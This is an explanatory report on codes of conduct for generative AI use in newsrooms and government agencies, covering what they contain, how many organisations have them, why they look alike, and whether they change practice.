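# Codes of conduct for generative AI use in organisations: what they contain and whether they change practice

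## What an AI code is and how many organisations have one

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to instructions. It reached the general public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and people soon began using it at work. Employers responded by writing AI codes, which are an organisation's rules on how its own staff may use generative AI. Newsrooms, media groups and government bodies have written many of these codes since 2023.

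AI codes go by different names. For *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) gathered 52 from news organisations and professional bodies in 12 countries. Sixteen had "guideline" in the title, seven "policy", four "principles", and four had no such label. Three rules recur whatever the title: staff must keep confidential information out of AI tools, have a person check the output, and tell readers or colleagues that AI was used. Researchers know a fair amount about these documents but much less about what happens after staff receive them.

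Many authors also use "AI" to mean more than generative AI. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), follows the OECD's definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. A count of "AI guidelines" will therefore include some rules on other kinds of AI, such as tools that recommend articles to readers.

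### Laws, charters and suppliers' terms

An AI code is a set of rules an employer makes for how its own people use AI. It is separate from law, which applies to a newspaper whether or not the editor agrees with it. In December 2025, CNTI reviewed 188 government policy instruments for their effect on journalism, most of them binding legislation at some stage of approval. An outlet can comply with all of them without having an AI code.

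An industry charter comes from a body that speaks for a profession. Press councils, through which news organisations regulate themselves, have issued ground rules on AI, as have journalists' associations, and Reporters Without Borders has promoted its own charter. These charters have to suit a whole profession, so they stay general. A publisher can write more detailed rules for itself, and it employs the people who have to follow them. Four of the 52 documents that Becker and colleagues gathered come from professional bodies, which leaves 48 AI codes in the strict sense.

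An AI tool's terms of use are a contract between the company that makes it and whoever uses it. They set out, among other things, what the company may do with material that users type in. Newsrooms rarely have much say over these terms. Piasecki and Helberger (2025), whose work CNTI summarises, examined the terms of 16 AI tools and interviewed people who make decisions about such tools in newsrooms. Most of the contracts let the developer change the terms without notice. If an editor approves a tool because its terms look safe, a later change to those terms can put the newsroom's code out of date.

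Few outlets can avoid the problem by building their own software. Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025), in *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms*, asked British journalists where their main outlet's AI tools come from. Of the 357 who could answer, 57% said only outside suppliers and 34% said both outside suppliers and in-house teams.

### How a code could make a difference

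A code can improve an organisation's work only if the organisation has one, staff know it and follow it, and following it brings better results. For a newsroom or a ministry, better results mean fewer errors, fewer leaks and more public trust.

Codes lose some of their reach at each step between being adopted and being followed, and these losses multiply. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of staff work somewhere with a code, half of those know what is in it, and half of those who know it follow it, then codes govern the work of 15% of staff. This figure doesn't account for whether the rules are good.

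The second link is easy to overlook because managers who have circulated a document tend to assume that people have read it. About 470 respondents to a survey by Thurman and colleagues said their outlet had guidelines on at least one AI issue, but only 140 could say how often the outlet revised them. Some may have skipped the question, and people can know the rules without knowing the revision schedule, but this is a rough sign that respondents may not know their guidelines well.

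Staff can also know that a code exists and still not know what it permits. An employee of Business Insider, whose code is among the 52, told Digiday, a trade publication, that management's guidance set out principles but gave few specific instructions, leaving some AI tools neither approved nor disapproved. A company spokesperson said that Business Insider encourages all staff to use AI in ways consistent with its values and gives everyone access to a company-licensed model. Both accounts can be true. The Mexican outlet La Silla Rota has tried a more practical remedy, a custom chatbot that answers its journalists' questions about when they may use AI.

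The editors and policy specialists interviewed for Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) all said that an outlet needs training and some form of oversight as well as a written policy. But a survey by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, with 448 respondents in 86 countries, found that 61% of newsrooms offered no formal training for developing new skills. Mayhew (2026) reports the results in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, an article published in association with FT Strategies.

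The fourth link can break even when everyone follows the code. CNTI gives the example of AI translation tools that assume doctors are men and nurses are women. A reporter who checks the translation but does not read the original language well will probably miss the error.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call it decoupling when a rule exists on paper but the work goes on as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977) used the term in *Institutionalized Organizations*, writing about places such as schools, hospitals and public agencies.

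Organisations adopt many of their formal structures because public opinion, the courts, professional bodies and funders expect them. Having the expected offices, programmes and policies gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings resources and improves its odds of survival, whether or not the structures help anyone do the job. But general rules fit particular cases badly. A curriculum that the government prescribes, for example, may be wrong for the pupils in a particular classroom. If managers inspect the work closely, they create a public record of their own inconsistency, and if they drop the rule, they lose the legitimacy it brought. So they keep the rule but inspect less closely. They keep goals vague, treat inspection as a formality, and trust professionals to make the real decisions in good faith.

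Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They thought that people in such organisations often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and that trusting them may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. They also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ widely in practice.

The codes in the 52-document sample resemble one another in substance, and only four of the documents mention any means of enforcement. These facts are consistent with this description but don't prove decoupling. For example, an editor can discipline a reporter under the ordinary editorial rules even if the AI code doesn't mention enforcement. Establishing decoupling requires looking at the work itself.

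Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group who has worked on AI with Latin American newsrooms, writes that large outlets in the region draw up formal frameworks but rarely build them into the daily workflow. Meanwhile, she says, their journalists put the organisation's information into personal AI tools, sometimes free versions with no meaningful data protection. This is one practitioner's experience, and she gives no count.

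However, CNTI's review includes a study of tweets which found that journalists generally follow their employers' social media policies, even when those policies restrict what they can say. CNTI expects the same willingness to carry over to AI codes. It may, but AI use can be harder to check than public tweets. A reporter who pastes interview notes into a chatbot at home leaves no trace in the finished article.

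### How many newsrooms have one

Becker and colleagues could date 33 of their 52 documents. Three are from 2020, one from 2021 and 29 from 2023. The earliest, from January 2020, is an industry charter from the Finnish press council. The first employers in the sample to write rules were the Norwegian media group Schibsted and two public broadcasters, Bayerischer Rundfunk in Germany and the BBC, all before ChatGPT existed. The newest documents date from July 2023, so the sample covers only the start of the surge in codes.

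The sample doesn't show what share of news organisations had a code by then, because 127 of the 207 outlets the researchers contacted never replied. The researchers obtained 52 codes. Ten more outlets had a code but would not share it, seven were still drafting one, and 11 had none. The share of contacted outlets with a code therefore lies between 30% (62 of 207), if none of the silent outlets had one, and 91%, if all of them did.

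Excluding the outlets that didn't reply gives 62 out of 80, or 78%, which is more misleading because it could be mistaken for the share of outlets that have a code. The researchers found 33 of the 52 codes online and got another 11 from third parties. Outlets with a code could therefore be counted without answering an email, while those without one were counted only if they replied. The team had also chosen countries where they knew of codes or expected to find them, and had mainly approached the leading outlets in each. The study set out to describe what codes contain, so these are not faults in it. *Uncovering Similarities in News Organisations' AI Guidelines* (Simon, 2023) adds that little is known about why some organisations adopt a code while others hesitate.

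Surveys of journalists can provide information about outlets that don't disclose whether they have a code. Thurman and colleagues surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. Of these, 56% used AI for work at least weekly, and 16% had never used it for a journalistic task. Sixty per cent said their main outlet had protocols or guidelines on at least one of the six AI issues the survey asked about.

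The 60% figure leaves out everyone who answered "don't know", which cut the base to 779. If every missing respondent counts as a "no", it drops to about 47%. It is also a share of journalists rather than outlets, so an outlet with many reporters weighs more than a small magazine. The survey's definition of AI included rule-based automation as well as generative AI.

Journalists at publicly owned media were much more likely to report guidelines than those at private and commercial outlets. On human oversight, 72% did, against 42%, and the gap was about as wide on the other issues. Thurman and colleagues suggest that public media expect more scrutiny, which fits Meyer and Rowan's account, in which outside expectations drive adoption. But publicly owned outlets were also about twice as likely to offer AI training (57% against 29%), and an organisation that only wanted guidelines for show would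 have less reason to pay for that.

A survey from the same autumn had very different results. Radcliffe (2025) surveyed 221 journalists in more than 70 countries of the Global South and emerging economies for the Thomson Reuters Foundation report *Journalism in the AI era*. Of the respondents, 81.7% used AI in their work, 13% said their workplace had an official AI policy and 79.1% said it had none. So at least six in ten were using AI without any policy that they knew of.

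The difference between 13% and 60% probably reflects a real gap between richer and poorer media markets, but the two numbers are not comparable. Radcliffe's respondents were alumni of the foundation's training courses who chose to answer a survey about AI, and he says they are not a representative sample. He also asked whether the company had a "published policy", so a journalist whose editor had circulated an internal memo could honestly answer no. Thurman and colleagues asked about protocols or guidelines on particular issues, which is a much easier standard to meet.

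Use has kept rising since. In a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets, about a fifth did not use AI, down from a third a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, puts adoption among journalists at 82%, up from 77%, according to Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade*. Medianet's 2026 figure for Australia is lower, at 54%.

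Managers report less AI use than reporters do, perhaps because they see less of it. In RTDNA's *AI and OTT use up, NextGen TV use drops* (2025), a survey of American television news directors, only 32.6% said their station was doing something with AI. This figure and the reporters' higher one could both be right, because news directors were describing their station and reporters their own work. If so, some reporters are using AI where no manager has thought to write a rule.

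Recent figures on the codes themselves are scarce. In February 2026, CNTI still cited Radcliffe's survey for the share of newsrooms without a policy, but warned that the figure had almost certainly changed. It judged that guidance on AI in newsrooms was not yet universal. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that many news organisations are still at an early stage of working out who controls their AI systems and who answers for mistakes. It cites the FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA survey, in which 57% of the 448 newsrooms had "no AI representation" in their organisations.

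### Government and other workplaces

Governments can require their agencies to adopt a code. In the United States, a federal order obliges agencies to write policies on generative AI. Whether an agency there has a policy is therefore largely a matter of compliance, and the first doubt is how much its staff know about it.

Among other workplaces, public relations has been surveyed repeatedly. Muck Rack (2026) found that 51% of public relations professionals work in an organisation with a policy on AI use, up from 21% in 2024. Public relations is a single profession that adopted AI early, so the figure is a poor guide to offices in general. The share of the profession using generative AI has barely changed over the past year, at 76%. Even if everyone covered by a policy uses generative AI, a quarter of the profession uses it at an employer with no policy on it.

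## What newsroom codes say

Most of what researchers know about the contents of newsroom codes comes from 52 documents Becker and colleagues collected in 2023. For each of 12 countries, they listed up to six organisations, by weekly audience, in each of eight categories such as newspapers, news agencies and public broadcasters, and added outlets local experts recommended. Eleven of the codes are from Germany and seven each from Sweden and the United States, while only one each is from Brazil and India. Thirty-one were not in English, so the researchers translated them with DeepL, a machine translation service, and checked the results where they or a native speaker could read the original.

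Two coders then answered the same 35 questions about every document, such as whether it contained any means of enforcement. They disagreed on 68 of 1,820 answers, under 4%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, averaged 0.94, with a minimum of 0.73. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, so another careful reader would probably get similar results.

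The table gives the number of codes, out of 52, that cover each topic, but not how thoroughly they cover it. The codes range from 87 to 3,972 words, and one with a single vague sentence on protecting sources counts the same as one with a page of instructions. The counts are identical in the 2023 preprint and in the peer-reviewed version that Becker and colleagues published in *Digital Journalism* in 2025.

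| Topic | Codes that cover it |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | 47 |
| Permitted uses | 45 |
| Human supervision | 44 |
| Pitfalls of AI | 36 |
| Forbidden uses | 35 |
| Future updates to the code | 33 |
| Data privacy | 28 |
| Protection of sources | 28 |
| Algorithmic bias | 19 |
| Dependence on technology companies | 5 |
| Means of enforcement | 4 |

### Agreement on principles, silence on practice

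Disclosure of AI use is the most common rule, but 39 of the 47 codes that require it give no instructions on how to do it. Of the other eight, three require a note at the end of the article, two a disclosure in the byline, two an entry in a register and one a text box. Codes also differ on when staff must disclose. One outlet recommends a label when AI "is used as more than a mere aid" and leaves its staff to decide what that means.

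Of the 44 codes that require human supervision, 34 apply it to every text or product, five apply it sometimes, and five don't specify. Only 14 require people to supervise the algorithm as well. Supervising the algorithm matters most for systems that recommend articles, because they produce a different list for each reader and no editor can look at them all.

In 2023, newsroom codes permitted AI more often than they prohibited it. Twenty-nine allowed it in distribution, which includes headlines, summaries and social media posts. Twenty-three allowed it in gathering information and ideas, and 22 in editing and processing. Hardly any banned it from a whole stage of the work. But at each stage, between 22 and 26 codes, roughly half, had no rule on AI.

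Data privacy and source protection each appear in 28 codes, though not always the same ones. All seven Swedish codes cover source protection, for example, but only one covers data privacy. The guidance on these subjects is mostly to keep confidential or unpublished material out of AI tools.

Commercial outlets wrote more detailed codes than publicly funded organisations. Thirty of the 39 commercial codes (77%) name both permitted and forbidden uses, against four of 13 in the publicly funded group. This surprised Becker and colleagues, since people often expect public broadcasters to be more careful about ethics. The comparison is a little unfair because the sample has only nine public broadcasters. The other four members of that group appear to be the professional bodies, which have no newsroom to instruct. Without them, the public broadcasters' share would be at most four in nine, still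 well below the commercial share. The study also lists Sveriges Television, Sweden's public broadcaster, as commercial.

Becker and colleagues call the great majority of the codes "essentially toothless" on enforcement, and even the four that mention it give few details. The count of four may be somewhat low. Fifteen of the documents are for outside readers only, and an outlet has little reason to describe its disciplinary procedures to the public. Some organisations also have longer internal rules that the researchers didn't see. But the other 37 documents were written at least partly for staff, and at most four of them mention enforcement.

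None of the codes covers the environmental impact of AI, the working conditions of the people who help train it, or its use to monitor employees. None includes a request for the audience's views.

### Why the codes look alike

Becker and colleagues explain the resemblance with a 1983 theory by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. They argued that three pressures tend to make organisations in the same field grow alike, a process they called institutional isomorphism. Coercive pressure comes from the law, public expectations and other organisations on which an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure arises when managers are unsure what to do and copy an organisation that seems to be succeeding. Normative pressure comes from a profession whose members share ideas at conferences and carry them from one employer to another.

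The evidence is strongest for mimetic pressure. The trade press and industry conferences widely discussed early codes from the BBC and Bayerischer Rundfunk, and fieldwork by one of the researchers found that other outlets had drawn on them. Some outlets refused to share their codes for fear of looking amateurish next to their peers, so they were evidently watching one another. As evidence of normative pressure, the researchers point to the small circle of people who work on AI in journalism, many of whom meet through a programme at the London School of Economics.

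Their case for coercive pressure is weaker. They treat AI itself as the coercive force because it has similar effects everywhere, but DiMaggio and Powell meant pressure from other organisations and from society. If AI invents facts in both Oslo and Toronto, newsrooms in the two cities face the same problem and may solve it in the same way without any pressure to conform.

This common-problem explanation is the main rival to isomorphism. Journalists in many countries already valued accuracy, independence and transparency, so 44 organisations didn't need to imitate one another to decide that a person should supervise a tool that makes things up. In their preprint, Becker and colleagues dismissed this idea as less elegant, citing Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. But that principle could just as easily favour the common-problem explanation. The journal version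 drops the argument and leaves the question to further research, which is the better position.

The researchers classed almost two-thirds of the features as homogeneous, meaning that more than 60% of the codes handled them in the same way. That is a fairly low bar. If 52 outlets each tossed a coin to decide whether to cover a topic, more than 60% would make the same choice about one time in eight. Two-thirds is far more than that, so chance doesn't explain the resemblance. But some of it consists of shared omissions. For example, the 48 codes without any means of enforcement are counted as agreeing on that feature.

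A comparison with social media codes offers some support for isomorphism. Facebook and Twitter worked much the same way everywhere, and the newsrooms using them had the same professional values, yet earlier researchers found little uniformity in newsrooms' social media rules. If a common problem were enough to produce similar codes, those rules should have been similar too. However, this argument compares results from different research teams, which used different methods and small samples.

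Two later sources add evidence of copying. CNTI reports that nearly all the early codes came from richer countries and that later codes elsewhere borrowed from them, without necessarily covering local concerns such as the poor quality of AI transcription. Newsrooms solving their own problems would probably have covered transcription. For *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum*, Lohn and Simon (2025) interviewed 12 senior managers at the Financial Times and found that comparison with the rest of the industry was one of nine factors that shape how the newspaper discloses AI use. Lohn was the newspaper's own product director for AI, which gave her unusual access but also a stake in the subject. The other factors include legal requirements, AI suppliers' conditions and the risk of error, so even at one newspaper both explanations, copying others and solving its own problems, seem partly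 right.

### The test of borrowed wording

The preprint also contains a more direct test of copying, which the journal version leaves out. If outlets copied from one another, their codes should share phrases.

The researchers first stripped each document of numbers, punctuation and common words such as "the" and "on", and put everything in lower case. They then cut it into overlapping sequences of five words and represented it as a vector, a list of numbers showing how often each sequence occurs. For two documents with vectors A and B, the cosine distance is

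1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

where A · B multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the vectors. A distance of 0 means that the documents contain the same sequences in the same proportions, and 1 means that they have none in common. Suppose that two codes each contain 100 different sequences, once each, and share ten of them. Then A · B is 10, each vector has length 10, and the distance is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9.

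For comparison, the researchers ran the same calculation on ten general editorial codes, which cover matters such as accuracy and conflicts of interest. The most common distance between two editorial codes was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with above 0.6 between two AI codes, so the AI codes were less alike in wording.

The AI codes were less alike than the editorial ones, which seems to count against DiMaggio and Powell's theory. They argued that uncertainty speeds up convergence, and newsrooms were far less certain about AI in 2023 than about conflicts of interest. Becker and colleagues reply that editorial codes have had much longer to converge and that the process has only begun for AI. They may be right, but they could also have claimed support for the theory if the AI codes had been more alike, so the comparison is a weak test of it.

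The measurement has problems too. Thirty-one of the 52 codes were machine-translated, which changes the wording of borrowed phrases. If a Swedish editor translated a paragraph from the BBC's code, and DeepL translated it back, few five-word sequences would stay the same. The method therefore misses nearly all copying between languages, and the codes did cluster by language. The two most similar AI codes came from the British broadcaster ITN and Canada's CBC, both written in English. The benchmark is also small, with ten documents making only 45 pairs, compared with 1,326 for the AI codes.

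The distances look odd because, by the formula, a distance of 0.5 between two codes of equal length means that they share about half of their five-word sequences, which is a lot for documents from different organisations. The software may have compared something shorter than five words. Becker and colleagues say that codes can agree in substance despite different wording, and the coded topics are a better guide to that agreement. The BBC and Bayerischer Rundfunk codes were at the centre of the main cluster, which fits the idea that others borrowed from them, but a code that covers the usual subjects in the usual terms would also end up there.

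Comparing the codes by date would be a better test. If outlets copied the earliest codes, the 33 codes with known dates should resemble those more closely over time. There is no particular reason to expect that trend if outlets were solving a common problem.

### From a near-ban to AI-written reports

News organisations that agree on supervision and disclosure still disagree about whether AI may write the news. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compares the public AI codes of ten European news organisations. Seven of the ten are also in the 2023 sample, so the paper partly re-examines the same organisations' rules. All ten require human oversight. The Financial Times, Le Parisien and Süddeutsche Zeitung state that people write all their articles, while the German magazine Der Spiegel and the Dutch news agency ANP allow AI to write articles under supervision.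 The Financial Times and the Norwegian tabloid VG forbid photorealistic AI images, which ANP, Le Parisien and Der Spiegel allow.

The table below summarises six codes, roughly from the strictest to the most permissive. The Financial Times and ANP rows follow Kaffee and colleagues' coding. The other four rows are based on the codes themselves: The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a student newspaper; the guidelines of Nine Publishing, owner of the Australian newspaper The Age; France Médias Monde's *Guide to Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a French public broadcaster that works in 21 languages; and The Washington Times' *AI policy*, from an American daily.

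| Code | Permits | Forbids | Leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stanford Daily | AI as a search engine and for scraping documents | Drafting and editing, including with Grammarly; shaping ideas | Where gathering information ends and shaping ideas begins |
| Financial Times, according to Kaffee and colleagues | Illustrations, data analysis, transcription, translation | AI-written articles; photorealistic images | How to deal with errors and bias, which it covers only with warnings |
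| Nine Publishing | Initial research, ideas, data analysis, headlines, key-point summaries | AI-written stories; use of unchecked results | Whether AI brings a "genuine benefit" to the task |
| France Médias Monde | Generative AI as an aid, within limits | Replacing the editorial work of journalists | Where aid turns into replacement |
| ANP, according to Kaffee and colleagues | Articles, images, translation, story ideas, possible sources | Publishing AI output without editorial approval | How to deal with errors and bias, which it covers only with warnings |
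| The Washington Times | Reports written with AI or by AI | Publishing any report without review and approval by editors | How much checking makes a review "rigorous" |

A study like the one from 2023 would count both the Financial Times and The Washington Times as requiring human supervision. At the Financial Times, this means that a journalist writes the article and checks any help AI gave, while at The Washington Times an editor may be checking a report that no journalist wrote. The editor's review matters much more in that case, because it is the only point at which a person deals with the text.

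Even strict codes that ban AI-written articles can still allow AI to write other published text. Nine Publishing bars AI from writing stories but lets it suggest headlines and the key-point summaries that many readers see first. The Financial Times (FT) has a chatbot, Ask FT, that answers subscribers' questions from nearly two decades of its journalism. Lohn and Simon found that the FT labels AI features more prominently when no journalist checks the output than when a journalist has edited it.

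France Médias Monde (2025) firmly distinguishes generative AI from search engines, but The Stanford Daily allows its reporters to use AI as a search engine. A reporter who follows the Daily's rule could still pick up a fact the AI invented, and would then depend on ordinary reporting habits to catch it.

Kaffee and colleagues found no list of suggested uses in the BBC's code, but it was the only one of the ten with a rule on factual accuracy. It requires staff to assess AI output for "accuracy and reliability", while the other codes that raised the subject only warned that AI makes mistakes. On bias, only The Guardian and the Belgian-Dutch group Mediahuis went beyond a warning. Their codes require staff to guard against bias or watch for it, but an editor would struggle to tell whether a reporter had complied.

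Kaffee and colleagues also examined ten European universities. By their coding, nine cover privacy and sensitive data, compared with half of the news organisations, although the universities mostly give warnings rather than the prohibitions found in newsroom codes. The universities' guidance is more practical about tools and about who decides. Four provide Microsoft Copilot under terms meant to keep the university's data from being stored or used for training, and Aalto University in Finland lets teachers submit student work only to systems it has approved. Most let the teacher decide whether students may use AI in an assignment, but expect the teacher to announce the decision. Many newsroom codes also rely on judgement, without saying who should exercise it.

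The universities are not representative, since the researchers had to check 27 to find ten with public guidelines. Rules for an exam are also easier to write than rules for a breaking story.

### Whether the gaps of 2023 have closed

Nobody has repeated the 2023 count on current codes. de-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds (2024) analysed 37 guidelines from 17 countries and found much the same shared principles, including transparency, accountability, fairness and privacy. CNTI counts 97 distinct documents across the three peer-reviewed studies of newsroom codes. In February 2026, it concluded that few codes turn their priorities into concrete steps or include clear oversight mechanisms, and that some call for "proper" or "appropriate" use without defining either term. CNTI acknowledges that research lags behind practice, so its conclusion mostly describes the first generation of codes.

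The newer texts suggest progress on some of the gaps. On enforcement, The Washington Times warns that violations can lead to dismissal, and The Stanford Daily treats AI text that a writer hasn't disclosed to editors as plagiarism, which newsrooms already know how to handle. On responsibility, The Guardian revised its editorial code in March 2026 to require senior approval for significant uses of AI, according to Creative Brands' *The Guardian updates editorial code to define clear rules for generative AI*. The Financial Times has an internal register of AI use, the only one that Kaffee and colleagues found, which would let the paper check afterwards which tool produced what. Outlets that publish new rules are probably among the more conscientious, so these individual cases don't show how far the industry has moved.

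Some rules have also become much more specific. In May 2026 The New York Times told its freelancers not to use AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing, as Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reports. This wording is hard to misread, while vaguer terms leave editors and reporters to argue about each case. CNTI gives the example of "excessive" photo retouching, a term whose meaning newsrooms have argued over for years.

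Newsroom codes seem to have improved least in how they deal with outside technology. Only five of the 52 early codes dealt with dependence on technology companies. CNTI still finds that codes rarely cover buying AI tools and focus more on the output than on the system behind it. Requiring a person to check each article does not stop a tool from quietly favouring certain stories or sources.

Contributors are another weak point, because most of the early codes were written for the newsroom. The New York Times has separate rules and approved tools for its staff, so a freelancer and a staff reporter on the same story may work under different rules. The Financial Times' general *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) binds contributors as well as employees. In August 2026 the paper put a note on a guest column because its author, a Harvard professor, had used AI to condense his own text. In *Time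 for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, Tofel (2026) doubts that banning this kind of use makes sense when Microsoft Word has long flagged problems in people's sentences.

By contrast, the Wall Street Journal that summer defended an opinion piece that the financier Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Nieman Lab then contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied would accept AI-written op-eds, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) recommends that newspapers publish a rule on AI use for contributors and collect a statement about AI use with each submission.

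In 2023, only two codes also set an interval for updates. Some outlets now revise theirs often. France Médias Monde adopted its code in November 2023, revised it in May 2025 and had another version by December. *On Controlled Change* (2025) draws on interviews in Dutch newsrooms. One journalist describes the code as a "living document" for internal use, and others describe guidelines as guardrails that encouraged them to try new tools.

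*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms, cites a finding by Dodds and colleagues that constant changes to codes leave journalists unsure what they may do. A newsroom whose code names particular tools and tasks has to keep rewriting it as the software changes, and staff have to read each revision.

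## What government codes say

Federal agencies in the United States follow instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, when they write their AI codes. The current memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), replaced one from the Biden administration in April 2025. It gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

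The memorandum requires agencies to set clear expectations for staff on appropriate AI use, and to plan how to bring any existing AI guidelines into line with it. Only one sentence deals with a generative AI policy in particular. It says that within 270 days (by 29 December 2025) agencies "should develop a policy" on acceptable use of generative AI, with safeguards and oversight. Most of the surrounding clauses use "must", so strictly speaking OMB recommended a generative AI policy rather than requiring one. The distinction seems to have mattered little. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described the clause as a requirement. By then, 11 of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed already had guidelines on appropriate use, so for most of them the memorandum was a reason to revise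 a code rather than write a first one. The Department of Homeland Security had issued its policy in October 2023.

OMB left the contents of AI policies almost entirely to the agencies. GAO has urged it to specify the privacy risks that agencies should consider when writing those policies, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Two American codes and a Canadian one

The US Department of Energy, which oversees nuclear weapons and the national laboratories, approved its policy on the last day of the 270-day deadline. The Department of the Interior, which manages national parks and other public land, signed its policy seven weeks late, on 18 February 2026. The table compares the Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* with the August 2026 version of the Government of Canada's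 *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*. The Canadian guide covers the whole federal government, and each institution may write more specific rules.

| Clause | US Department of Energy | US Department of the Interior | Government of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Federal staff; contractors mostly stay under existing rules; most research is exempt | Employees, contractors and affiliates | Federal institutions and their employees |
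| Tools | Those that security officials have authorised | Approved tools, plus public ones for non-sensitive data | Secure government tools, plus public ones for non-sensitive data |
| Data | Only what the particular tool has clearance for | Sensitive data only in approved environments | No personal or sensitive data in tools the government doesn't manage |
| Who answers for the output | The user | No explicit rule, but a person must review anything that goes into official documents | The user |
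| Disclosure | Compulsory for direct AI output with legal or binding effect | Staff "should" cite AI in official content it generated or significantly influenced | Staff name the tool and version, and tell their manager |
| Training | Mandatory, under requirements due by the end of June 2026 | "Highly encouraged" | Institutions must make it available |
| Records | Prompts and outputs may be federal records | Freedom of information law may apply to prompts and outputs; keeping records is best practice | Staff document activities "of business value", which usually leaves out routine drafting |
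| Penalty for breach | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own |

The two American codes differ in whom they cover. Interior's applies to both employees and contractors. Energy's leaves contractors, who run most of its national laboratories, under existing laws and orders, except for a clause on handling data that applies to them too. It also exempts most research, so it covers a federal scientist who uses a chatbot to draft a memo to headquarters, but not one who uses it to analyse experimental results.

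The US Department of Energy requires security officials to authorise each product, usually through FedRAMP, the government's programme for vetting cloud services. Open-source models need an equally rigorous assessment. The Department of the Interior instead sets a "trust boundary", a security perimeter around data. Staff may use sensitive material within the boundary, and may use generative AI outside it, even through free personal accounts, as long as they enter nothing sensitive and no other guidance forbids it.

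Interior's approach is more realistic than a ban, since anyone with a browser can open a chatbot, but it depends heavily on individual judgement. The department's examples of sensitive data include "pre-decisional" information, which covers a good deal of ordinary office writing. An employee who asks a free chatbot to tidy up a memo recommending one of three sites for a new campground would probably breach the rule, but asking it to summarise a published report would not. What is allowed can also depend on which mode of a tool the employee uses. Some tools have both a "work" mode, which draws on an employee's email and files, and a "web" mode, which sends prompts over public networks. The department can authorise the work mode for sensitive data but does not allow such data in the web mode.

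The Energy Department's data clause covers prompts "whether independent or aggregated", because questions that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information together. Anyone unsure whether material is classified must ask a classification official before entering it. Canada prohibits entering personal information into public tools because the supplier might keep a copy, which makes the entry an unlawful disclosure.

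Canada and Energy both make the user responsible for the accuracy of what the tool produces, and Energy expects more checking where the risks are higher. Interior suggests asking the model for its references and validating answers against independent sources. The second suggestion is much better, since, as the Government of Canada notes, these tools can cite sources that don't exist. Canada tells staff not to use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed", yet allows them to draft briefing notes with it, which also need to be accurate. The sensible reading is that staff shouldn't rely on the tool for facts, though that isn't quite what the instruction says.

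The disclosure rules differ most. Energy "strongly favors" transparency but makes a label compulsory only for direct output with legal or binding effect, so an employee could reasonably think that editing the text removes the duty. Interior's clause is much broader, covering documents for internal deliberation as well as publication, and it supplies a model sentence with blanks for the tool, month and year. However, it only says that staff "should" disclose. Canada's minimum is the tool and its version. The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation* describes a Privy Council Office report for Prime Minister Mark Carney with a note that staff had used "a generative AI tool" approved for public servants. The quoted wording doesn't name the tool.

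None of the three codes sets its own penalty for staff who break it, and most newsroom codes don't either. But government staff are also bound by laws that do have penalties. Energy's policy refers to a section of the criminal code under which a federal employee can go to prison for unlawfully disclosing trade secrets. Interior refers staff to its general rules of behaviour for computer users. These older rules mostly concern leaks and misuse of equipment. An employee who forgets to check a chatbot's figures or leaves off the citation is unlikely to have broken a criminal law, so for those clauses the lack of a penalty matters as much as it does in a newsroom.

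### Britain, Australia and the cities

The UK Government's AI Playbook updates an earlier framework, which dealt only with generative AI, to cover AI more widely. According to the government's *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector*, the playbook contains ten principles that civil servants should uphold and explains what AI can and can't do. The UK Government's shorter *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, from 2023, begins its summary with a rule never to put sensitive information or personal data into generative AI tools.

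Individual parts of the British government add their own rules. Government Communications, the profession of press officers and campaign staff, has a generative AI policy that commits them to follow the latest official guidance, including the Playbook, and to act in line with the Civil Service Code. Such a policy doesn't go out of date when the Playbook changes, but staff have to read the other documents to find out what it requires.

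Australia's Finance Department has issued internal AI guidance within a government-wide policy on responsible use. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* reports that staff must register certain uses that involve personal, sensitive, classified or protected information, and must consult or get approval before buying a paid tool. A committee oversees AI use across the department.

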